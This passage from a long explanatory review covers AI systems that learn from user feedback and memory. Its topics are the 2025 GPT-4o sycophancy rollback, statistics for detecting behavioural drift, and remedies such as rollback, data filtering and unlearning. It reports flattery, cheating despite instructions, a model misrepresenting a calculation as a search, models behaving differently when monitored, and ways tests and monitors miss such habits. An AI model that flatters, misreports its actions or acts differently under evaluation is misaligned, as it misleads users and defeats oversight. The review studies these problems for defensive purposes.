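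These rates show that the effect can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The team designed the conventions to cause errors, chose related tasks and tested only GPT-4o, now an old model.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) found much less trouble with notes that contain logins. The researchers gave agents a shared memory containing 763 logins that belonged to 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps an agent needed, the notes it retrieved included someone else's login, yet a DeepSeek model used another person's login in none of 60 ordinary runs. When the researchers removed the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs. Naming the owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one.

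Unlike a login, which obviously belongs to someone, a rule about lab tests looks like general advice. The results suggest that saving the rule as "for the dashboard team, count cultures as lab tests" might help, though So and colleagues didn't test rules of this kind. A model's knowledge offers some protection against false facts. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests of 20 models, which corrected planted facts on their own if the facts conflicted with what they had already learned. But a rounding rule doesn't contradict anything a model knows, so this protection wouldn't apply to it.

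Notes can also gain authority as agents reuse them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, describe agents that write down a user's claim and treat the note as trusted context in a later chat. By then, there may be no sign that it began as one person's opinion. In a shared memory like the hospital agent's, examples of a convention could accumulate. If the agent saves its answer to the second user as well, the memory contains two examples, and the agent is more likely to retrieve one when a third user asks a question. Yang and colleagues measured only the first step, from one user to the next, so it isn't clear how far the convention would spread.

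### Do users change too?

A system that learns from its users may also change how they behave. In a nine-week randomised trial, Amazon's 2020 rewriting system for Alexa led to about one extra interaction for every two requests it corrected. People used Alexa more when it understood them better, which also gave the system more data to learn from.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them, which makes the users more confident. The chatbot then learns from those more confident users. The users mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent support, although it partly echoes what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. The researchers call it "lock-in" when a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

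They describe this with a mathematical model in which users and a chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user regularly makes a new but imperfect measurement. The strength of the feedback is

loop factor = number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated certainty in full, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it by a factor of ten. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the loop factor is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Each trip from the users to the chatbot and back therefore turns one unit of old certainty into 1.21. Old errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes sure of a wrong answer. If the factor is below 1, the echoes die away and everyone eventually reaches the right answer.

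Whether a chatbot with millions of users is above the threshold depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If a chatbot averaged its users' beliefs, giving each of n users a weight of 1/n, the loop factor would equal λ₂ for any n. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the chatbot's belief more than their own.

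The researchers also simulated the process with 100 agents, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what they had said. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps and after 200 rounds held almost identical views. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but copies of one small model may be much easier to persuade than people.

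Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After the release of some new versions, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. They regard this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. But a new version may attract different users or encourage people to use the chatbot for different tasks, which could narrow the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. In some cases the range increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the chatbot. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that people's beliefs have become less accurate.

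Research on recommendation systems, which suggest videos or news stories, gives mixed support to the idea. Some randomised trials have found that these systems create echo chambers, other studies have found the opposite, and reviews have not settled the question. Qiu and colleagues also note that some forces work against lock-in, including fact-checking by users and abilities that models gain from sources other than people. These forces are probably strongest where mistakes are obvious. An Alexa customer knows straight away when "play lady" brings up the wrong song, but someone who has picked up a false belief from a chatbot may well give it a thumbs-up when the chatbot repeats it.

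## How would anyone notice?

In ChatGPT's two best-documented cases, the goblins and the flattery, users complained before OpenAI understood what was wrong. The flattery is more worrying because OpenAI had tested that update in several ways and most of the results looked good.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

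Besides the new reward based on users' ratings, the April update included changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of memory and fresher data.

OpenAI reviewed models in four main ways before a release. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly checked for direct harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also ran an A/B test and had expert staff talk with the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". The automated test results generally looked good and the A/B testers seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought it felt slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

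A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had built many candidate versions. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one it came to call HH and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly.

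The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI went with its good numbers despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called wrong.

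The rest happened quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- **Friday 25 April.** The release was complete. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was showering them with praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot saw potential in it.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap.
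- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version. This took around 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.
- **Friday 2 May.** OpenAI published its detailed account.

The version that OpenAI restored had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included GG among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

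OpenAI said the combined changes had weakened the main check on flattery, but called this an "early assessment". The newspaper reported more firmly that the teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of training the same model again without the thumbs signal to see whether it still flattered people. So it is reasonable to treat the ratings as a cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much they contributed.

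### Why good results were weak evidence

The A/B test measured almost the same thing as the new reward, so a flattering model should do well in both. Daily visits aren't much more independent of the reward, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A useful check would have measured something the reward didn't, such as whether experts thought the advice was good, or whether users were glad a month later that they had taken it. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

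This problem affects any learning loop that evaluates its updates with the same signal it trains on. A bigger A/B test wouldn't solve it, because people did like the new version and the test would only make the company more certain of that.

OpenAI had thought of sycophancy, even if it hadn't built the test for it into its release process. A habit that nobody has imagined is harder to guard against. OpenAI counted goblins only because a researcher had happened to notice a few. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a standard set of tests can find only what its designers had in mind.

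### How many responses does it take?

Suppose a developer has thought of goblins and wants to know whether a new version mentions them more often. A model's answers vary, so a few extra goblins could be chance. The number of responses needed from each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if nothing has changed, the test will still raise an alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that if the rate really has gone from p₁ to p₂, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

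The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, but suppose it was 1 response in 10,000, so that it rose to 2.75 in 10,000. Then

n = 7.84 × 0.000375 ÷ 0.000175² ≈ 96,000

With 96,000 responses from each version, the developer would expect about 10 goblins from the old one and 26 from the new one.

ChatGPT would collect that many messages in about two minutes, even if each of 500 million weekly users sent only one a week. After release, a company of that size has plenty of data and mainly needs to know what to count. Before release it has much less, and a hospital or university that pays for every reply may never have enough.

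The number of replies needed can also be higher than the formula gives, because the formula treats every reply as independent. Kaplan calculates that it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model to tell a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. But when Kaplan asked the same question in several wordings, the answers tended to agree, which made the variance of some comparisons, and therefore the number of replies needed, up to three times as large.

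### Too many alarms

A developer who doesn't know which habit to expect might track hundreds of them. If it tests 500 words and mannerisms at the 5% significance level, about 25 will appear to have changed in a new version even if none has. A company that released updates every five hours, as Cursor has done, would get about 120 false alarms a day, and staff would probably soon stop reading them.

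In Kaplan's study, each of 40 model set-ups answered the same questions twice, with nothing changed in between. Two of the 40 set-ups still showed a significant difference between their two sets of answers, which is the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% threshold by 500 gives 0.01% for each habit, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole list to at most 5%. In the formula, 1.96 becomes 3.89, and the number of responses needed to detect the goblins rises from 96,000 to about 274,000, a fairly modest increase for checking 500 habits at once. Another remedy, which needs fewer responses, is to retest only the habits that raised an alarm, using new data.

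Repeating the same check many times also produces false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, of 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which other companies' software uses a model. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, which costs little and can reveal small changes. That makes more than 4,500 checks a day, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced over 200 false alarms daily. The study instead reported a change only if the difference between one day's results and the next was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Even with this strict rule, it found that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method can show a customer that something has changed, but not whether the model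 now flatters people or merely runs on different hardware.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method for repeated checks that sends the same prompts each time and combines the evidence using e-values, which are scores that average no more than 1 if nothing has changed. If the developer keeps a suitable running product of these scores, the chance of it ever reaching 20 without a real change is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

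### Hidden groups and small steps

An average over all users can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose a chatbot encourages reckless plans in 1% of its answers, and an update raises this to 5% for a group that accounts for 2% of the traffic. The rate for everyone else stays at 1%, so the overall rate rises only to 1.08%. By the same formula, detecting the change takes about 250,000 responses from each version if all users are counted together, but only about 280 from each if the group is measured separately.

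A random sample of 14,000 responses would contain that many from the group, so separating the groups makes the required sample nearly 18 times smaller. But the developer has to know which groups to separate. For the goblins, the chosen personality was an obvious place to look, but a company may not record who uses a screen reader, and may have good privacy reasons not to. Splitting the data into hundreds of groups also brings back the false alarms.

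By the same arithmetic, a habit can become more common with each update and still pass every test. Suppose an unwanted habit appears in 1% of answers and each update makes it 6% more common. Detecting the first increase, from 1% to 1.06%, takes about 444,000 responses per version. A company that tests a few thousand will nearly always approve the update, and will then compare the next version against the new, slightly higher rate. After 12 updates the habit is twice as common, even though no test has shown a significant change.

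If the company had kept the original checkpoint and compared the twelfth update with that, it would have needed only about 2,300 responses from each. A frozen checkpoint is useful because it can't drift along with the models it is compared with. It becomes less convenient as it ages, because the comparison also includes every deliberate change made since, and somebody has to sort the wanted changes from the rest.

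ChatGPT's flattery may have built up this way. The March version was already too flattering, so comparing HH with its predecessor would have understated how much more flattering the chatbot had become since the previous year. Neither account gives sycophancy measurements for the successive versions, so this is a guess.

### What each method would have caught

The table gives estimates of how well seven methods would have dealt with three habits: the flattery, the goblins, and the harmful encouragement that a model in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues learned to give only to gullible users.

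| Method | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins | Bad advice for gullible users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, repeated for every version | Yes, with a test for flattery, which OpenAI lacked | Only if someone had listed the word | Only if the tests included notes about gullible users |
| Frozen old checkpoint | Would reveal a slow build-up, given the same test | Would reveal a slow build-up, given a word count | Same problem as a fixed test set |
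| Breakdown by user group | Little help if everyone was affected | Yes, it pointed to the Nerdy personality | Yes, if the company could identify the group |
| Automated search for differences | Probably, since it was common | Probably not with 1,000 prompts | Unlikely without the notes |
| Replay of real conversations | Probably, if the search covered flattery | Possibly, in a very large sample | Possibly, if the replay kept the notes |
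| Staged release | No, the early users liked it | Only if someone examined the wording | No, the affected users liked it |
| User complaints | Yes, within about two days | Partly, since complaints about tone led to the search | Unlikely |

Repeating a fixed test set is the simplest method, and it works best with separate results for each kind of task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but requests for JSON, a common data format, produced more changes. One version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. A single average for correctness could easily hide this sort of failure. In the same trial, a function that passed all its tests one day failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider had quietly changed something, though a single failure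 could also be chance. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of requests to the permanent one, which should help catch problems the permanent set doesn't cover.

Kaplan found that an overall score can hide drift even when the tests cover the right subject. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of misbehaviour, two shifted clearly while the combined score didn't move. Test settings can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, then asked it whether it would seek more resources or power than a task required. When the model could reason before answering, it did about as well as a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could release a change its tests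 missed.

Automated search is meant to find differences without a list of what to look for. Kempf and colleagues gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In one of the methods they compared, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. A language model then turned each group into a general claim, such as "the new version uses more tables". They checked the claims on 500 other prompts.

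A search for differences between the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of a newer one found several that Google hadn't documented. Researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Such a large increase in tables would matter a great deal to people who use screen readers, and an accuracy test would probably miss it.

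The search did worse with a planted habit. The team used a model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. Both methods they tested missed the assumption and found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and even then it seldom did. Rare habits are similarly hard to detect. If goblins appear in 2.75 of every 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a three-in-four chance of containing none.

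Developers can also compare the internal activity of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that learns to find patterns of activity present in one model and absent from the other. Without a list of behaviours to look for, it found patterns linked to Chinese Communist Party positions in two Chinese models, to American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and to refusing requests for copyrighted material in one of OpenAI's open models. This method might reveal a tendency that few test prompts bring out. But it requires access to the weights, so a customer who pays to use a closed model can't use it.

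### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now uses a method closer to ordinary use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common the known kinds will be. After release, it makes the same measurements on real traffic to check the estimates.

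The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate might be 15. The method was especially good at predicting large changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that when a rate changed by at least half, the method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Over all 20 kinds, however, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

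An automated audit of the replayed conversations would also have caught a habit that OpenAI hadn't anticipated before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The result is encouraging, though the team checked this afterwards, and the habit was fairly common. The method's least accurate forecast was for the same habit in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues think this happened mainly because the simulated setting didn't match the real one closely enough.

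OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Its search for unknown habits looked for misconduct, so it might have missed a habit like mentioning goblins. A single check before release may also soon become inaccurate. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, although OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during that time.

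People outside the company can do a weaker version of this. When the team replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough to spot a large change, and the method doesn't require the developer to share its records.

### What complaints leave out

Staged releases and complaints can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, because they draw on real people's use of the system. After the April update, OpenAI planned to offer some new versions first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. Written complaints from such volunteers would probably have been more useful than the A/B test, which recorded mainly what people liked. A longer trial might also have helped, since people who enjoy flattery at first may find it annoying after several days.

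But people complain about what annoys them. Users who found the flattery ridiculous got the update withdrawn in a weekend, but some of those who believed it may not have wanted to report it. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble, though they weren't complaints. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not for signs of distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

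Complaints are also less useful when users can't see the habit. Cursor discovered from the rate of edits that its agent was asking too many questions, but an agent that skips a slow test without saying so will save its user time and may well get a good rating for it.

### When a model suspects a test

All methods that rely on test questions assume that the model treats them like questions from real users, and that assumption is getting weaker. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports two of the findings: models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, and in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being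 evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the ones that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. But OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, though how much weaker is hard to estimate.

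Models are less likely to recognise a test that replays real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own conversations came from a test, it said yes for about 5% of the real ones, about 5% of the replayed ones and nearly all of those from traditional tests. But replayed conversations come from people who were talking to an earlier model. If the new model has learned a habit that appears only after several days of friendly conversation, or only with a kind of user who hasn't arrived yet, the replay won't contain the situation that triggers it.

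## Can a behaviour that has spread be taken back?

A developer can usually suppress an unwanted behaviour within hours. Removing it from the weights is much harder, and removing it from everything the faulty versions produced while in use is harder still.

Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot has been adding proverbs to everyone's answers. The company has six main remedies. The table lists them roughly in order of effort, except that unlearning comes last because it is meant to achieve the result of retraining with less effort.

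| Remedy | What it reaches | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop | Answers written while the instruction is in place | The habit in the weights |
| Restore an old checkpoint | The weights that every copy runs | Logs and outputs from the faulty period |
| Remove the reward | Future updates | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Filter the training data | The next model trained on those data | The current model, and any examples the filter misses |
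| Retrain | The weights | Traces in the old weights, unless the company starts again from a clean checkpoint |
| Unlearn | Chosen knowledge or behaviour in the existing weights | Often enough for it to come back |

An instruction applies as soon as the company adds it to the system prompt, as OpenAI's instruction against goblins did in Codex. But the model may not follow it. Zhao and colleagues told a model not to cheat, and it still cheated.

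An instruction may trigger the behaviour it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The prompt was meant to keep the model from taking on this character elsewhere, and without a system prompt the model mostly didn't. But when the researchers told it never to adopt unexpected characters, and formatted the question as in training, it called itself Hitler in a substantial share of its answers. The model may have linked the character to the prompt's wording more than to its meaning. The training was unusual, and results varied a lot between training runs.

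### Ten days and 48 versions

Restoring an earlier checkpoint replaces the weights themselves. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025. It works best when the developer notices the fault early. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Delay costs more when updates are frequent. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If a faulty update goes out and nobody notices for ten days, the number of versions affected is

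10 days × 24 hours ÷ 5 hours = 48 versions

Restoring the last clean checkpoint discards the faulty update and the 47 that followed it. If each of those 47 raised the share of edits that users keep by 0.05%, together they would raise it by about 2.4%, close to the whole gain that Jackson and colleagues reported for Composer 1.5. The rollback may also undo repairs. If one of the discarded updates taught Composer to stop issuing broken tool calls, the broken calls would return.

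The company also has to find the last version without the habit. If it kept all 48 versions and the habit appeared suddenly, engineers could test a version near the middle, then keep halving the range that contained the change until they found the faulty update, which would take at most six tests. But if the habit began in 1% of answers and became 6% more common with each update, it would reach about 16% after 48 updates, and no single version would stand out. The company would then have to decide how much of the habit to accept in order to keep the improvements made by the same updates.

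### Why engineers can't just subtract the bad update

After 48 updates, a model's weights are the original weights plus 48 sets of changes. Engineers can subtract the faulty set, but that doesn't undo its effect on later updates, which all started from a model that already had the fault. Suppose answers average 100 words until a faulty update adds a 15-word proverb to each. Users complain that answers are too long, and later updates cut 15 words of useful material. If engineers then subtract the proverb update, answers shrink to 85 words because the later cuts are still there.

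The engineers could instead go back to the clean checkpoint and repeat the other 47 updates without the bad data. At five hours each, that would take nearly ten days. Reusing stored data should be quicker, but those data record how people responded to the faulty versions, so the repeated training would lose the advantages of on-policy data.

Repeating the updates also requires good records. As McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, a model's final weights depend on its starting weights, the training data and the order of that data. The training algorithm, called the optimiser, also usually keeps running averages from earlier steps. If the developer saves the weights but not these averages, training won't resume exactly where it left off.

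To remove a behaviour from later training data, the developer needs data provenance, a record of where each example came from and which training sets it entered. Every conversation and rating should be tagged with the model version that produced the answer. An engineer could then exclude everything from the ten bad days with one search, instead of reading millions of conversations. Jackson and colleagues don't say which of these records Cursor keeps.

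Keeping good records of where training data came from can conflict with privacy. Anthropic separates ratings from users' identities, which protects the people who gave them but would presumably make it harder to remove every rating from one dishonest seller of vitamin pills.

### Changing the reward

A developer who doesn't want to lose ten days of updates can leave the new version running and correct it through further training. Removing the reward for proverbs stops it from strengthening the habit, but doesn't directly weaken the habit. Penalising proverbs should work faster. Cursor did something like this when it began to count broken tool calls as failures.

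Frequent updates can speed up the reversal. If a corrected reward made the habit 20% less common with each update, ten updates would reduce it to about a tenth of its former level. With an update every five hours, that would take about two days.

The new reward can remove the habit only if it covers every situation in which the habit appears. It also has to outweigh the thumbs-up ratings that users who liked the proverbs will keep giving.

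### The habit may already be in the next model's data

Rolling back a model or improving its reward does not remove the answers that the faulty versions produced. Those answers may already be in another model's training data, as happened with GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins. Researchers call a chain of models trained on one another's outputs a lineage.

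In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls and followed that preference through three lineages of ten generations each. In each generation, they repeated the number-list test of subliminal learning by training a fresh copy of the original model on lists generated by the previous model.

The first models mentioned owls in every answer to 20 requests to choose an animal. One generation later the rate was 55.6%, and by the tenth generation it was 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

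When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction that owl training had produced. The researchers added the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original to an untouched copy. With the strongest version of this change, and still no system prompt, the copy mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. A developer who tested a tenth-generation model without its usual system prompt could wrongly conclude that the habit had gone, when it had only come to depend on that prompt.

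The experiment may make persistence look more likely than it is in practice. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because the first models in those lineages had produced plenty of usable lists. They also used LoRA, the method that Nief and colleagues traced the effect to. Each generation learned from only one predecessor, whereas a real training set mixes many sources. Vo and colleagues cite another study, which covered seven traits, in which repeated training usually left a trait steady or made it fade. But the lineages in their own experiment passed on a habit through lists of numbers, while a company's logs would contain the proverbs themselves.

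### Can anyone find the examples responsible?

The proverbs are fairly easy to filter out because an engineer can search for them. For less obvious habits, researchers use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The developer then removes the examples with the highest estimates and retrains the model.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested several attribution methods on a small version of the training for OLMo 3, an open model. They used 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, liberal-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a method identified as causing a behaviour generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. The model still told users that their feelings were valid after filtering,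 even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern". Even stripping all the bold type from the data didn't reduce the share of answers that used it. Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

The same methods did much better when the bad examples came from one narrow source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the data in different ways and retrained.

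| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| A gradient-based estimate of influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee suspect that the persistent behaviours belonged to an assistant character that OLMo had learned in earlier training, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work might bring that character out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a developer who filters the latest round of data may miss the source of the behaviours.

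A habit can also come from small effects spread across a whole dataset. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often an OLMo 3 model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Preference tuning raised this rate from 12% to 32%, although they found no examples of a model giving in this way in the data. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 answer pairs had little effect.

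The difference between the models that wrote the two answers in each pair seems to have caused the change. In half the data, the preferred answers came from a large model that often gave in to users, and the rejected ones came from a small model that rarely did. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. A fleet could have the same problem if its developer keeps marking the newest version's answers as preferred over an older version's. The model might then learn whatever distinguishes the two versions, including habits that can't be seen in any single answer.

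Attribution has had some successes with this kind of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an earlier OLMo model that learned during preference tuning to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples the method identified as responsible, then retraining, significantly reduced this compliance. Blank and colleagues used the same method for filtering, so its failure there probably had more to do with the behaviour they were trying to remove than with the method. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that removing the highest-scoring examples reliably reduced a bad trait, but that some simpler methods failed when the data looked unfamiliar.

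Developers can try to correct a behaviour by adding training examples as well as by removing them. The models in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) learned to reject false statements and then began to reject true ones. Removing some of the rejections from the training data reduced the problem, and so did adding examples that accepted true statements. Adding examples may suit a developer who can see what is wrong but can't find every example that caused it.

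### What retraining leaves behind

Retraining a model from a clean checkpoint on clean data is the most thorough remedy, but it is expensive and requires knowing which data are clean. Developers more often keep training the faulty model on good examples.

Dubiński and colleagues took versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. After training on all 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate rose about tenfold, but only to 0.41%, when a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code examples. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

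The retraining removed nearly all of the bad behaviour. A remaining rate of 0.41% hardly matters for a habit like using proverbs, but it might for something dangerous, because a product with 100 million conversations a day in that format would produce 410,000 bad answers a day. The company could also miss them if it ran only the standard tests.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour without retraining it from the beginning. McKinney and colleagues describe a common version of the goal, which in simplified form is to maximise

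loss on what the model should forget − γ × change in its other answers

The loss is high when the model gives an example a low probability, so raising the loss on unwanted outputs makes them rarer. The number γ sets how strongly the method limits other changes to the model.

The main weakness of unlearning is that the removed material tends to come back. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model that had unlearned a subject with one whose developers had filtered the subject out before training. Researchers then trained both models on data, half of which concerned that subject. The unlearned model recovered its knowledge within 50 training steps, after about 13 million tokens on the subject. The filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens to learn it. The unlearned model therefore seems to have kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

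Cursor collects billions of tokens in each training cycle, so 13 million would be at most about 1% of one cycle. The models are very different, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Still, it suggests that a busy fleet could relearn something quickly if its users kept bringing it up.

Earlier experiments also showed that unlearning can be undone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned, then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance. This is worrying for systems that are updated often, because ordinary training might bring a habit back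 without anyone rewarding it again.

According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), removed knowledge comes back because existing methods mostly alter the largest patterns in a model's internal activity, which later training easily restores. Much less came back with the paper's method, which alters smaller patterns. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) presents evidence that lasting removal depends on which weights change, and that the total amount of change predicts it poorly.

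McKinney and colleagues also found that further training weakened their unlearning. But they could save the change they had made to the model's weights and apply it again afterwards, which often worked. A fleet developer could add this step to every release, which would keep the habit under control as long as no release skipped it.

A fleet needs to keep removed material forgotten and still learn new tasks, but a model that strongly resists relearning might also be worse at learning other things. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether an unlearned model can do both.

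Most of this evidence concerns factual knowledge, often about dangerous subjects, that a model learned early in its training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning holds up better for information learned in later fine-tuning, which is when a model would learn from users. A recent habit may therefore be easier to remove than these experiments imply, although none of them tested habits learned from user feedback.

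### Users who want the old behaviour back

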